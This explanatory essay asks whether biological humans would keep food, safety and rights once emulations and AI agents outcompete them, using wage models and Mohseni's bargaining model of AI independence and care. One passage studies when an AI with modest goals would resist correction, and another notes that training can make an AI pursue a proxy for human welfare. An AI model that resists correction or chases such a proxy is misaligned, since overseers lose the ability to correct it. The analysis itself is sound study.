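# Would Competition Among Digital Minds Leave Biological Humans Unprotected?

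## What are digital minds, and why would humans need protection?

A digital mind is software, such as an uploaded person or an AI agent, that pursues goals, does economic work and can run in as many copies as the available computers can hold. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to biological humans if such minds did most jobs more cheaply than humans. Humans would first lose their wages. Their food, safety and legal rights would then depend on the property they already owned or on what digital minds chose to provide, and minds competing hard with each other might have little to spare.

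### Emulations and AI agents

An emulation (or upload, or em) is software that reproduces how a particular human brain works. To make one, a neuroscientist would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and connect the models in the pattern shown by the scan. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. The emulation would act like the original person. Whether it would also feel anything is a separate question that doesn't affect the economics.

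Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The research institute HHMI Janelia, with Google and other partners, has mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Emulation of mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

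AI agents, which are trained rather than scanned from a brain, already do paid work. Hanson wrote about a world where uploads arrive before human-level AI, but so far AI has advanced faster than uploading.

Much of Hanson's argument survives the change of order, because an AI agent can be copied as easily as an emulation and needs the same chips and electricity. But emulations would be "psychologically human", as Hanson put it in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, so an uploaded mother would presumably start out caring about her biological children. An AI agent has no relatives and starts with the goals that training gave it, which can differ from the goals its developers intended. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes that researchers have already observed this gap. Consent matters mainly for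 emulations, because Hanson's argument needs at least a few people who would agree to live as many copies, whereas the operator of an AI agent can just start another one.

### Hanson's argument about copying and wages

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is indifferent to whether more of her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start with all her training but without her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, no one has to donate the money, because the copy can borrow enough to buy its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

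The same reasoning then applies to both lawyers. They keep copying themselves while the wage exceeds their minimum, and each new lawyer pushes the wage down a little, until it nears the lowest wage that any such upload will accept. Even if most uploads refuse to take part, the result changes little, provided that a few accept and cannot conspire to keep wages up. The trade ends up with more lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the earlier lawyers lose their work. Lenders would also finance copies who plan to learn a new trade, so trades in which no upload is trained would follow, though more slowly.

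Two things could halt the fall. Perhaps almost no capable upload thinks copies worth making at the going wage. Hanson expected this limit to give way, because the uploads willing to work for least would leave the most copies. The other limit is subsistence: below some income an upload works so much worse that it cannot pay even for its poorer life. In the interview with io9 he described the resting point as a sum, which in symbols is

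w ≈ r + T/N + m

where w is the wage, r the cost of renting and running the hardware, T the cost of training one mind for the job, N the number of copies that share this cost, and m whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training costs a million dollars and a million copies share it, T/N is one dollar per copy. With enough copies, r is nearly all that remains.

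Hanson thought that a legal minimum wage would put its jurisdiction at a disadvantage and tempt employers to hide copies. A guaranteed income would also fail if copying stays free. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that uploads could double their numbers in days, so a state that promised each of them an income would quickly go bankrupt. The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's picture a "dismal, elitist utopia" and wanted a basic income and a slower transition. When the two debated in 2006, Hanson answered that uploads would displace humans by costing less, whether or not they were more capable, and that only severe limits on copying could keep upload wages high. Hughes's objection concerns who should get the wealth and does not refute Hanson's account of why wages would fall.

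One version of the wage argument for AI agents doesn't assume anything about what pay a copy would accept. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (AGI here means AI that can replace human workers in every task) starts from a standard production function, Y = A·L^a·K^b, where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Because a is less than one, adding workers lowers the wage. With a = 0.6, ten times as much labour cuts the wage to about 40 per cent of its old level if technology and capital stay the same.

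AI agents would also build factories and improve technology. If capital grew tenfold as well, and a and b sum to one, the wage would stay the same. The long-run fall in wages therefore also depends on production needing something that investment cannot increase, such as land, and on technical progress eventually slowing. Epoch AI's author guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages dropping below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

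*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) forecasts a milder outcome. A human who does a job frees the computing power that would otherwise do it, and computing power always has other uses, so wages settle at or below the value of the computing saved. On average, they end up higher than before AGI. The two forecasts differ mainly because Restrepo's model lets computing grow without bound, with no fixed resource limiting production, while Epoch AI assumes a fixed supply of land. Even in Restrepo's model, though, labour's share of total income falls to zero, so humans could earn a decent wage and still hardly matter to the economy.

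### When would a mind cost less than a meal?

A rough calculation shows how far off the crossing point is. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about that many. Renting one on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If a digital mind on one such chip did exactly what a human worker does, competition would hold the human's wage to $2.35 an hour, or $18.80 for an eight-hour day.

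The World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* puts the average cost of a healthy diet in 2025 at $4.28 per person per day, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The human can afford this diet until the hourly wage drops to about 54 cents, less than a quarter of the rent. According to chip sales data from Epoch AI, the computing a dollar buys has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. If rents fell to match, the wage would reach 54 cents in a little under four years.

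The brain estimate is the least certain number here. Carlsmith's main method gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second, and he thought there was a less than ten per cent chance that doing the brain's work requires more than 10^21.

| Operations per second needed | Hourly cost at the March 2026 rent | Years until a day's wage no longer buys a healthy diet |
|---|---|---|
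| 10^13 | 2 cents | already past |
| 10^15 | $2.35 | about 4 |
| 10^17 | $235 | about 15 |
| 10^21 | $2.35 million | about 38 |

A trend in chip prices can't be relied on for 38 years, and a faithful emulation of one person may need more computing than an AI agent that only matches the person's work. Bare survival also costs less than a healthy diet. Máximo Torero Cullen, chief economist of the Food and Agriculture Organization, told a United Nations press conference in July 2026 that staple foods supply half the calories in a healthy diet for 13 per cent of the cost. A diet of staples alone would therefore cost about $1.10 a day, which changes the second row from four years to seven. But people also need shelter and medicine, which add to the cost of survival.

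Rents need not follow chip costs in the short run. The H100's rent rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026 because buyers wanted more chips than they could get. This illustrates Restrepo's point that while computing is scarce, its price reflects what it could earn elsewhere. Hanson's formula describes what happens once factories can produce hardware quickly, and in that case the gap is already narrow. A $26,000 H100 that runs for five years costs 59 cents an hour, before electricity, buildings and the rest of the server.

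### What protection covers

If wages fell below the price of food, humans could still live on dividends, state benefits or charity, but somebody other than an employer would have to keep them alive and secure. This protection covers much more than food, and digital minds would want some of it too.

| Protection | Would digital minds need it too? |
|---|---|
| Courts and enforceable contracts | Yes: a copy that starts in debt needs a lender, and the lender needs a way to collect |
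| Peace | Yes: war destroys data centres and power lines |
| Power supply | Yes, at data centres more than in homes |
| Defence against crime | In part: an emulation has to fear the theft of a copy, a human has to fear assault |
| Food and farmland | No |
| Breathable air and clean drinking water | No |
| Mild temperatures | No: computers need cooling, but not weather that people can live in |
| Disease control | No |

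Neglecting the items in the lower half of the table would harm digital minds least. An em in virtual reality need never feel hunger or fall ill. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, describes em cities as very hot, with no room to waste on humans.

The upper half is somewhat reassuring for humans, but less than the word "yes" suggests. A court can enforce loans between digital minds without ever hearing a human plaintiff. Hanson expects a typical em office worker to run about a thousand times faster than a human, and a court running at that speed would get through almost three years of argument in a day.

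### Losing ground and losing everything

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the first, the losers' resources gradually pass to the winners until the losers have none left and die. In the second, the losers keep what they have, perhaps indefinitely and in undiminished numbers, but the rest of the world's population and wealth grows until the losers' share is close to zero. He was writing about all minds that are conscious and enjoy things for their own sake, including uploads, but the distinction applies equally well to biological humans.

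Bostrom counts even the second outcome as a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives go to other ends. But the two outcomes differ enormously for the safety of the humans alive at the time. In Hanson's baseline, the em economy doubles every month, so it is about 17 million times larger after two years. A family whose wealth stayed the same over those two years would own a vanishingly small share of the world's wealth but could eat as well as before. It might even do better. Hanson argued in 1994 that people with shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and get steadily richer.

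This assumes that the price of food stays the same and that nobody takes the family's property. If either assumption fails, the second sense turns into the first. Bostrom doubted that property would stay secure in the long run, while Hanson expected uploads who lived and traded under the same institutions as everyone else to have little reason to revolt.

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone who values it, whether or not they paid for it. Free riding means leaving others to pay. Bostrom's example of a public good is the survival of minds that still enjoy life. A million agents may all want those minds to survive, but any one agent's money makes almost no difference, so each spends it on something else and the minds disappear.

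The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Mohseni distinguishes it from the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before digital minds existed. Humans do not return to that baseline if bargaining fails, because they can lose land, energy and materials to the AI, in a fight or through ordinary competition. Suppose a breakdown would cost them 40 per cent of their former welfare. Bargaining then guarantees them only 60 per cent. A peaceful deal that gives them 70 per cent is better than no deal, but still leaves them worse off than if AI had never appeared.

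Humans have bargaining power today because firms need their labour and states need their taxes and soldiers. Dividends, benefits and charity could replace wages, but only while someone with power has a reason to keep paying them. Which incentives to protect humans would remain once humans neither work nor compete?

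## Would digital minds still need anything from humans?

A digital mind that cares nothing for humans might still pay them for something useful, just as a factory owner has reason to keep a good supplier in business. If such trade lasted, it would protect humans regardless of what digital minds wanted.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, first published in 2024), he imagines that an AI doctor could use a gigaflop of computing power to provide a $1,000 appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200 of value in an hour. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for medicine would give up $1,000. It therefore goes to engineering, and the human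 doctor sees the patient even though the AI is better at medicine.

The human in this example has a comparative advantage in medicine because they give up less to practise it than the AI would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, but this supports wages only if AI is short of something that humans don't use. Smith suggests computing power. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that good jobs were possible, and he called for laws to stop data centres from taking the land and energy that humans need.

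Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but not what the job pays. Suppose AI medical care can be bought in any quantity, so that a fifth of a gigaflop replaces an hour of a human doctor's work. While a gigaflop earns $2,000 elsewhere, that fifth costs $400, and a human doctor who charges $200 is cheaper. If builders then add computers until a gigaflop rents for $500, the fifth costs $100, and patients will pay the human doctor at most $100 for the hour.

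Smith argues that a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for computing, so the price of computing keeps rising however much of it there is. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the value of an extra unit of computing settles at a fixed level, and so does the ceiling it puts on wages. His reasoning depends on bottleneck work, which is work the economy can't keep growing without, such as producing energy or delivering goods. If AI did half of this work and humans did the rest, the AI half would expand with every new data centre while the human half stayed the same size. It would soon be profitable to use computers in the human half too. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country can end up making both goods and setting their relative price.

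### Demand for human company

Some customers may insist on a human. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*, find it hard to see how computing could replace athletes, because spectators pay to watch people struggle and win. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society might choose to reserve for humans. With enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing even after machines can do everything.

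In Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht calculates a minimum share of spending that humans could earn. Suppose that 85 per cent of spending goes to things made without human labour, and that human labour makes up at least 30 per cent of the cost of everything else, such as elder care, surgery and live music. Humans would then earn at least 4.5 per cent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). Albrecht also cites experiments described by Alex Imas, in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent and of AI-made art by 21 per cent. Philip Trammell, whose objections Albrecht reports, expects a growing variety of products to reduce the effect of the preference for human-made goods. The original Coca-Cola's share of the soda market fell from half to less than a fifth because new drinks kept appearing, not because people stopped liking it.

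Both sides of this dispute assume that the buyers are human. A digital mind has little use for a massage, and an emulation that wants company can find it among other emulations. If digital minds did nine-tenths of the spending and bought nothing from humans, Albrecht's floor would drop from 4.5 per cent to 0.45 per cent. That money would also come from other humans, with one person's dividends paying another person's fees, so digital minds would lose nothing if the therapists and violinists stopped work.

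### Mohseni's bargaining model

The central quantity in Mohseni's model is how much digital minds would lose without humans. Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI, treated as a single party, gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so the pre-AI baseline is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of them to reach that baseline, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

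The AI's output is its capability, κ, times its share of the resources, 1 − x. It produces this much only if humans receive at least x̄, the share that sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its output drops to a fraction θ of κ(1 − x). This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them.

An AI with no care for humans compares two outcomes. If it pays them x, it produces κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and does without them, it produces κθ. Paying is worthwhile only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans need more than x_h, the share that restores their baseline, and their work stops if they get less than x̄. A deal that leaves each side better off than it would be without the other therefore exists only if

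θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

If x̄ is 5 per cent and x_h is 10 per cent, the limit is 0.9. At an independence of 0.5, any human share between 10 and 50 per cent benefits both sides. At 0.85, the range narrows to between 10 and 15 per cent. At 0.95, which is above the limit, the AI will give humans at most 5 per cent, leaving them with 62 per cent of their former welfare.

| Productivity of resources in human hands, compared with before AI | Share humans need to regain their baseline | Independence at which exchange fails |
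|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 10% | 0.90 |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.95 |

In the last row, humans could live as well as before on 1 per cent, but they need 5 per cent to keep working, so the limit is 5 per cent.

The condition depends on how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people. Capability cancels out, because an AI that becomes a thousand times more capable gains a thousand times more from human help but also produces a thousand times more without it. Mohseni assumes that AI's independence from people rises with capability, but does not try to prove it. Complete independence would require AI to do all the work that humans do, and robots to build and run the whole supply chain for computing.

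### Bargaining power, competition and threats

A mutually beneficial deal may exist without being the deal that humans get. Mohseni uses a version of John Nash's bargaining solution, which selects the share that maximises

(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p

where u_H and u_A are what humans and the AI get from the deal, d_H and d_A are their disagreement points, and p is the AI's bargaining power, which stands for advantages such as patience and speed. Suppose that independence is 0.5 and that a breakdown would cost humans 40 per cent of their former welfare. With the same 5 and 10 per cent shares as before, the formula gives these results:

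| AI's bargaining power | Human share of resources | Human welfare, compared with the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 134% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 91% |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 62% |

The percentages in the last column depend on the welfare curve that Mohseni chose, so what matters is whether they are above or below 100. Half of the AI's output is at stake, and it could give humans half of everything, but a tough bargainer gives them just enough to keep them working. When Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters, a mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62.3 per cent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 36.8 per cent. Those figures reflect the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

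Competition among AIs would help humans. Suppose several AIs bid for human partners, but humans can work with only one of them. The winner produces κ(1 − x) and the losers produce κθ, so each AI raises its bid, x, until the two are equal, at x = 1 − θ. At an independence (θ) of 0.5, humans would get half of all resources, however hard the AIs bargained. At 0.95 they would get 5 per cent, and a hundred more bidders would not raise that share, because none would offer more than human help is worth. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party instead of competing, and only humans whom no other human can undercut would gain.

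Humans could demand more if they could do damage. If γ is the fraction of its maximum output that the AI would lose in a conflict, it will accept human shares of up to 1 − θ + γ. An AI with an independence (θ) of 0.95 that would lose 10 per cent in a conflict would give up as much as 15 per cent to avoid one, which is enough to restore the baseline. If the AI were fully independent, the threatened loss would have to be larger than the share that humans need.

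Humans would struggle to maintain such a threat as the AI's output grows. If they can destroy only a fixed amount, say by cutting power lines, and output grows tenfold, a threat to destroy 10 per cent of it becomes a threat to destroy 1 per cent. This is the only point where the AI's capability matters directly. An AI held back only by threats would also do better if there were no humans at all, so threats are a poor basis for partnership.

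### Wages and leverage after full automation

Korinek and Suh's model shows how the dependence might end. It divides all work into small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and machines take over harder tasks as technology improves. Early on, automation raises wages, because output grows and labour is still scarce compared with capital. Later, wages fall because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. Once machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. In a simulation where full automation arrives within five years, wages collapse after about three.

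In this model, wages collapse before humans lose their leverage. Because the tasks are complements, output falls to zero if workers abandon the ones only humans can do. A general strike at 91 per cent automation would therefore still halt the economy, even though wages had already collapsed. Once machines can do every task, output is proportional to capital plus labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, a strike by every human would then reduce output by one-eleventh. The AI's independence would have jumped from 0 to 0.91, just past the limit of 0.9 in the worked example. Falling wages would give humans some warning, but they would have to organise while a strike could still halt the economy.

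The real economy is unlikely to switch so cleanly, and much would depend on how much computing power existed when AI became able to do the last essential task. Restrepo's model, which from that point treats human labour as an addition to the world's computing power, allows a rough estimate. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, eight billion people would contribute 8 × 10^24. Restrepo uses a figure of 10^21 for the world's computers, based on a 2023 estimate. To supply nine-tenths of the total, computers would need to reach about 7 × 10^25, which would take 16 doublings. That would happen in 2039 at one doubling a year, or in 2055 at one every two years, assuming that software for every job existed by then. If a brain's work takes 10^18 operations per second, computers would need ten more doublings to reach the same share.

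Many people could still have jobs. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's suggestion that AI may never take over most human work because the work isn't important enough to be worth automating. He gives hospitality, crafts and customer support as possible examples of supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, and writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Keeping these jobs might be good for workers, but it would give them no leverage, because the economy would hardly slow if they stopped working.

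In Restrepo's model, total wages end up higher than before AGI because a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If the economy uses everyone efficiently, workers must earn at least as much outside the zone as they could inside it. Thompson and colleagues are less sure. The proof starts from an economy with no automation, but today's workers already gain from partial automation and may lose those gains. Owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work adds to output. And the economy needs materials and energy that neither labour nor computing can replace. Restrepo agrees that the argument fails when production needs such inputs, because workers in the zone would have to compete for them, but he expects AI to expand their supply.

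### The horse analogy

Horses are the standard example of workers whom technology made unnecessary, as in Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by 88 per cent, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960 (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and their feed was getting cheaper. But as Smith explains in Noahpinion, they also took up urban land and their keepers' time, and both were worth more in other uses once there were motor vehicles.

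Albrecht thinks the analogy with horses leaves out what happens to the money that a machine saves. Horses had essentially one job. When AI makes one human service cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, which may require human labour. The industries that buy the most software pay 67 per cent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 per cent in the industries that buy the least. For human labour to collapse, he argues, no dollar spent anywhere in the economy could pay for human work.

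That test is too strict. Three million horses remained in 1960, and nobody would call that a success for horse labour. The software figures also come from a period when no program could do the rest of the job, so they are weak evidence about a time when one can. A better reason to doubt the analogy is that humans, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them, although human safety would then depend on owning property rather than on being useful.

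Horse numbers did recover, to about 9.2 million by 2003, according to an industry survey that counted animals the older figures may have missed. They recovered mostly because people enjoyed having horses for companionship and recreation. In Mohseni's bleaker example from biology, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired a pathway that made them dispensable.

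### New tasks, or being left alone

New work for humans may keep appearing. Smith points out that nobody was a digital media marketer or a dance therapist in 1950, and humans now do a far wider variety of tasks than when nearly everyone farmed. If some new tasks always needed a human, AI would never become fully independent.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, a job that generative AI created, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that could already do each step could do the job as soon as it appeared. For humans to stay ahead, there must always be harder tasks that they can do and machines can't yet. In that case, with the values used in the simulations, wages rise forever as long as the fraction of tasks left to humans shrinks by less than about 18 per cent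 a year. But a human brain has finite computing power, so Korinek and Suh take seriously the case in which the harder tasks run out.

A more direct reply accepts that humans may become useless but denies that this is dangerous. Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI with no need for humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, they will be no worse off than they were before AI, even when bargaining fails and trade ends.

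Restrepo's zone without AI shows humans in that position, and it works only if they keep their fields and power stations. AI can take these without attacking, by outbidding humans for land, energy and materials. Economic growth may shrink the share of resources that humans need, but a fully independent AI that doesn't care about humans and has nothing to fear from them still gives up some output with every acre it leaves alone. It would want that land if its goals can always absorb more resources, though an AI with modest goals might not.

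## Would minds that care about humans pay enough?

An AI that cares about humans would leave them some resources even if it needed nothing from them. Developers might train this care into an AI, and emulations would bring it with them from their human lives. How much such minds would give depends on what else they could do with the resources and on whether they expect others to give instead.

### One AI that cares

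In Mohseni's bargaining model, care is a number, α, between 0 and 1. The AI ranks outcomes by the sum

(1 − α) × its own output + α × human welfare

so at 0 it wants only output, and at 1 it wants only human welfare. Suppose it no longer needs humans. Giving them x_h, the share of resources that restores their pre-AI baseline, costs the AI κx_h in output, where κ is its capability. It raises human welfare from zero to b, the baseline payoff. By its own values, the AI gains from this only if

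α > κx_h / (κx_h + b)

The baseline payoff is about 0.632. If humans need a tenth of all resources, α must be at least 0.61 when capability is 10 (1 ÷ 1.632) and 0.99 when it is 1,000 (100 ÷ 100.632). This means the less capable AI must be willing to give up 1.6 units of output for one unit of human welfare, and the more capable one 158 units.

Even these weights may not be enough. An AI whose weight is just above the minimum would rather give humans a tenth than nothing, but it might prefer to give 5 per cent, because the first few per cent help humans most. If it bargains hard, it will give the full tenth only if it would also rather give up the last small part than keep it. At a capability of 10, that takes a weight of 0.73.

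The exact numbers depend on the units for output and welfare, so 0.61 means little by itself. But with any fixed units, the required weight approaches 1 as long as the value of extra resources to the AI keeps rising relative to their value to humans. This relative rise could stop in two ways.

| Minimum weight on human welfare | Capability 10 | Capability 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans always need a tenth of resources | 0.61 | 0.99 |
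| Human productivity grows as fast as AI capability | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| The AI's goal is worth no more to it as capability grows | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the second row, resources in human hands become a hundred times as productive while the AI becomes a hundred times as capable. Humans then need only 0.1 per cent of resources, κx_h stays at 1, and so does the sacrifice. Mohseni doubts that this could continue forever. Better farming can reduce the land needed to feed a person, but the person still eats about as much.

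The third row covers goals that don't expand as an AI gains more means to pursue them. An AI that wants to run a railway well, for example, has little use for resources beyond what the railway needs. Mohseni compared such goals with insatiable ones in 294 combinations of parameters where the AI was highly independent, bargained hard and could do humans great harm. The median required weight was 0.98 if the value of the AI's output grew with capability, and 0.51 if it didn't.

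An AI with modest goals might still resist being corrected. Suppose the ability to correct the AI accounts for 30 per cent of the weight in human welfare, and the AI fully achieves its goal when left alone. In Mohseni's model, a hard-bargaining AI accepts correction only if it places a weight of at least 0.25 on human welfare when humans would use the power 10 per cent of the time, and at least 0.75 when they would use it 90 per cent of the time. Better oversight requires an AI that cares more about humans, but the required weight does not rise with the AI's capability.

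Training could also make an AI care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as people's answers to a satisfaction survey. If the survey score rises half as fast as true welfare, an AI with a weight of 0.75 bargains like one with a weight of 0.6, which is just below the minimum in the first row.

### Many minds that each care a little

Bostrom gave free riding as one reason to reject the argument that protecting humans can be left to the market because digital minds that value having them around can be expected to spend their own money on it. Free riding can be a problem even where everyone would be better off with a shared conservation fund.

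Suppose that 100 digital minds each value a unit of resources at 1 if they keep it and at 0.05 if anyone spends it on humans. A unit spent on humans is then worth 5 to the group. But the mind that spends it gives up 1 and gets back only 0.05, so none does. If every mind spent one unit on humans, each would gain 4, but a mind that kept its unit while the other 99 spent theirs would gain 4.95. Even with a million minds, when a unit spent on humans would be worth 50,000 to the group, no mind would spend one.

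Minds that care more would give something, especially while humans are badly off and a little help makes a large difference. Mohseni analyses this case using a result from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In equilibrium, a mind gives only if every mind that cares more has given all it has. This is because each donor stops giving when it values the next unit more for its own use, and at that point a donor that cares more would still want to give.

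The table below applies Mohseni's welfare curve to 100 equally rich AIs that do not need humans, with capability and human productivity both set to 10. Humans need 10 per cent of resources to regain their baseline.

| Weight each AI puts on human welfare | Human share if each AI decides alone | Human share if the AIs decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 60% |
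| 0.9 | 22% | 68% |

Because of free riding, humans lose most of what the AIs would jointly like to give them. They also fall below their baseline if the weight the AIs give them is under 0.73, the same threshold as for a single hard-bargaining AI. Bostrom's problem is therefore most dangerous when many AIs care about humans, but only weakly.

Moving wealth between donors would not fix this. Bergstrom and colleagues proved that a small redistribution among people who already contribute leaves the total unchanged, because the donor who gains wealth gives more and the one who loses it gives correspondingly less. Existing donors can also offset a new donor's gift by giving less. In the last row of the table, if an outsider gave humans 5 per cent of resources, the hundred AIs would cut their own gifts from 22 to 17 per cent.

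AIs that help humans only because humans are useful to them face the same difficulty. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that a thriving human population can support every AI lineage (a family of AI systems that share the same weights or infrastructure), including those that contributed nothing. Humans could reward the helpers, for instance by repairing them first when a failure hits many systems at once. But someone has to work out which AIs helped, and because everyone benefits from that work, each person has a reason to leave it to others. Repair also becomes less useful as a reward once AIs can repair themselves.

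Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example of how much free riding can waste. Ten billion people own $100 trillion between them. Each values a dollar spent on a private project, such as simulations of themselves, five billion times as much as a dollar spent on new civilisations that everybody would like to exist. If they act alone, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on private projects and nothing on the new civilisations. If they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the new civilisations, and everyone prefers the result.

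Researchers at Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would let people make such deals voluntarily, but they found free riding surprisingly hard to prevent. A digital mind might even edit itself to stop valuing the shared good, so that it had no reason to sign up. A tax would avoid this problem if someone could collect it.

Copies of the same mind may be able to avoid the free-rider problem. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If the hundred minds in the earlier example were copies that all reasoned this way, each should expect the others to choose as it does. A copy that paid should then expect a return of 5 for 1, and none could expect to keep its unit while the others paid. But a copy that considers only the effects of its own payment will keep the money, because paying does not cause the others to pay. Copies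 may also stop thinking alike after years in different jobs.

### Protections that only bodies need

Free riding is less of a problem for protections that digital minds want for themselves. A mind that pays to keep the peace around its data centre also protects the people living nearby, who benefit without paying. But digital minds don't need breathable air or disease control, so only humans, or digital minds acting out of generosity, would pay for those.

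A limit on how much waste heat computers may release where people live might be worth 150 to humans and cost 100 in lost output. A judge who counted human and digital gains equally would approve it. But if the cost grew in proportion to the digital economy, the same judge would reject the limit once that economy had grown by more than half, even though humans needed it as much as before and nobody cared about them any less. After hundredfold growth, the limit would cost 10,000 and still be worth only 150 to humans.

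To keep the heat limit at a cost of 10,000, digital minds would have to value each unit of human benefit at 67 units of their own output. The number of people also matters. Feeding fewer people costs less, but a heat limit costs the same whether it protects eight thousand people or eight billion.

Scrapping the limit would not necessarily harm humans. With 10,000 at stake, digital minds could build cooled housing and indoor farms and still have a large net gain. Whether they would do so depends on whether humans have a legal right to the limit. If humans do, the minds must buy that right from them, and the two sides can bargain over a surplus of up to 9,850. If not, the calculation shows only that the minds could afford to compensate humans.

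The figure of 150 also depends on how it is measured. A person facing deadly heat can pay no more than they own to stop it, but might refuse any sum to endure it. A test based on what humans can pay will undervalue their protection most when they are poorest.

### If digital welfare is cheaper

Minds that care about welfare in general might protect humans less well than minds that care about humans specifically. An impartial mind would give to whoever gained the most welfare per dollar, and that may not be humans. For now, humans are cheaper to feed than digital minds would be to run. At March 2026 rents, running a mind on one H100 chip would cost $56 a day, about 13 times as much as a healthy human diet. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the money that feeds one human would run 76 digital minds.

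Health services with fixed budgets already turn down treatments that cost too much for the health they bring. An impartial emulation with thoroughly human values might come to see keeping biological humans alive the same way. Mohseni's α measures only the weight a mind gives to human welfare, so a deeply benevolent mind could still score close to zero.

The argument depends on digital minds feeling something, since 76 minds that work well but enjoy nothing add no welfare. It also depends on the claim that new happy lives can make up for neglecting existing people. Many people reject that claim, and digital minds trained on human writing or scanned from human brains might reject it too. They might feel bound by promises, or grateful to the species that made them.

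These objections apply more strongly to people already alive than to later generations, because a mind could keep every promise to living humans and still decide that the next generation should be digital.

### A small share of a vast economy

All this would matter much less if protection became nearly free. Suppose protecting every human took resources equal to all of today's world output, which is surely too high an estimate. After two years of growth in Hanson's baseline, those resources would be one 17-millionth of the economy. If digital minds then gave humans just 0.01 per cent of their income, humans would receive more than 1,600 times today's world output.

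Minds might give that much without any agreement. Forethought notes that one can describe people today as spending a fixed share of their budget on each kind of good, whatever its price. Minds with the same habit would give more as they grew richer. Under that assumption, coordination would not increase their spending on humans, but it would also be less needed.

However, giving up a small share of its wealth isn't necessarily a small sacrifice for a mind. If each doubling of its wealth matters equally to it, it will hardly notice losing one part in 17 million. But a mind that values its billionth computer as much as its first gives up just as much by sparing a given plot of land in a huge economy as in a small one. That is why growth alone didn't lower the requirement in Mohseni's formula. Humans needed a smaller share of the economy, but any given share was worth more to the AI.

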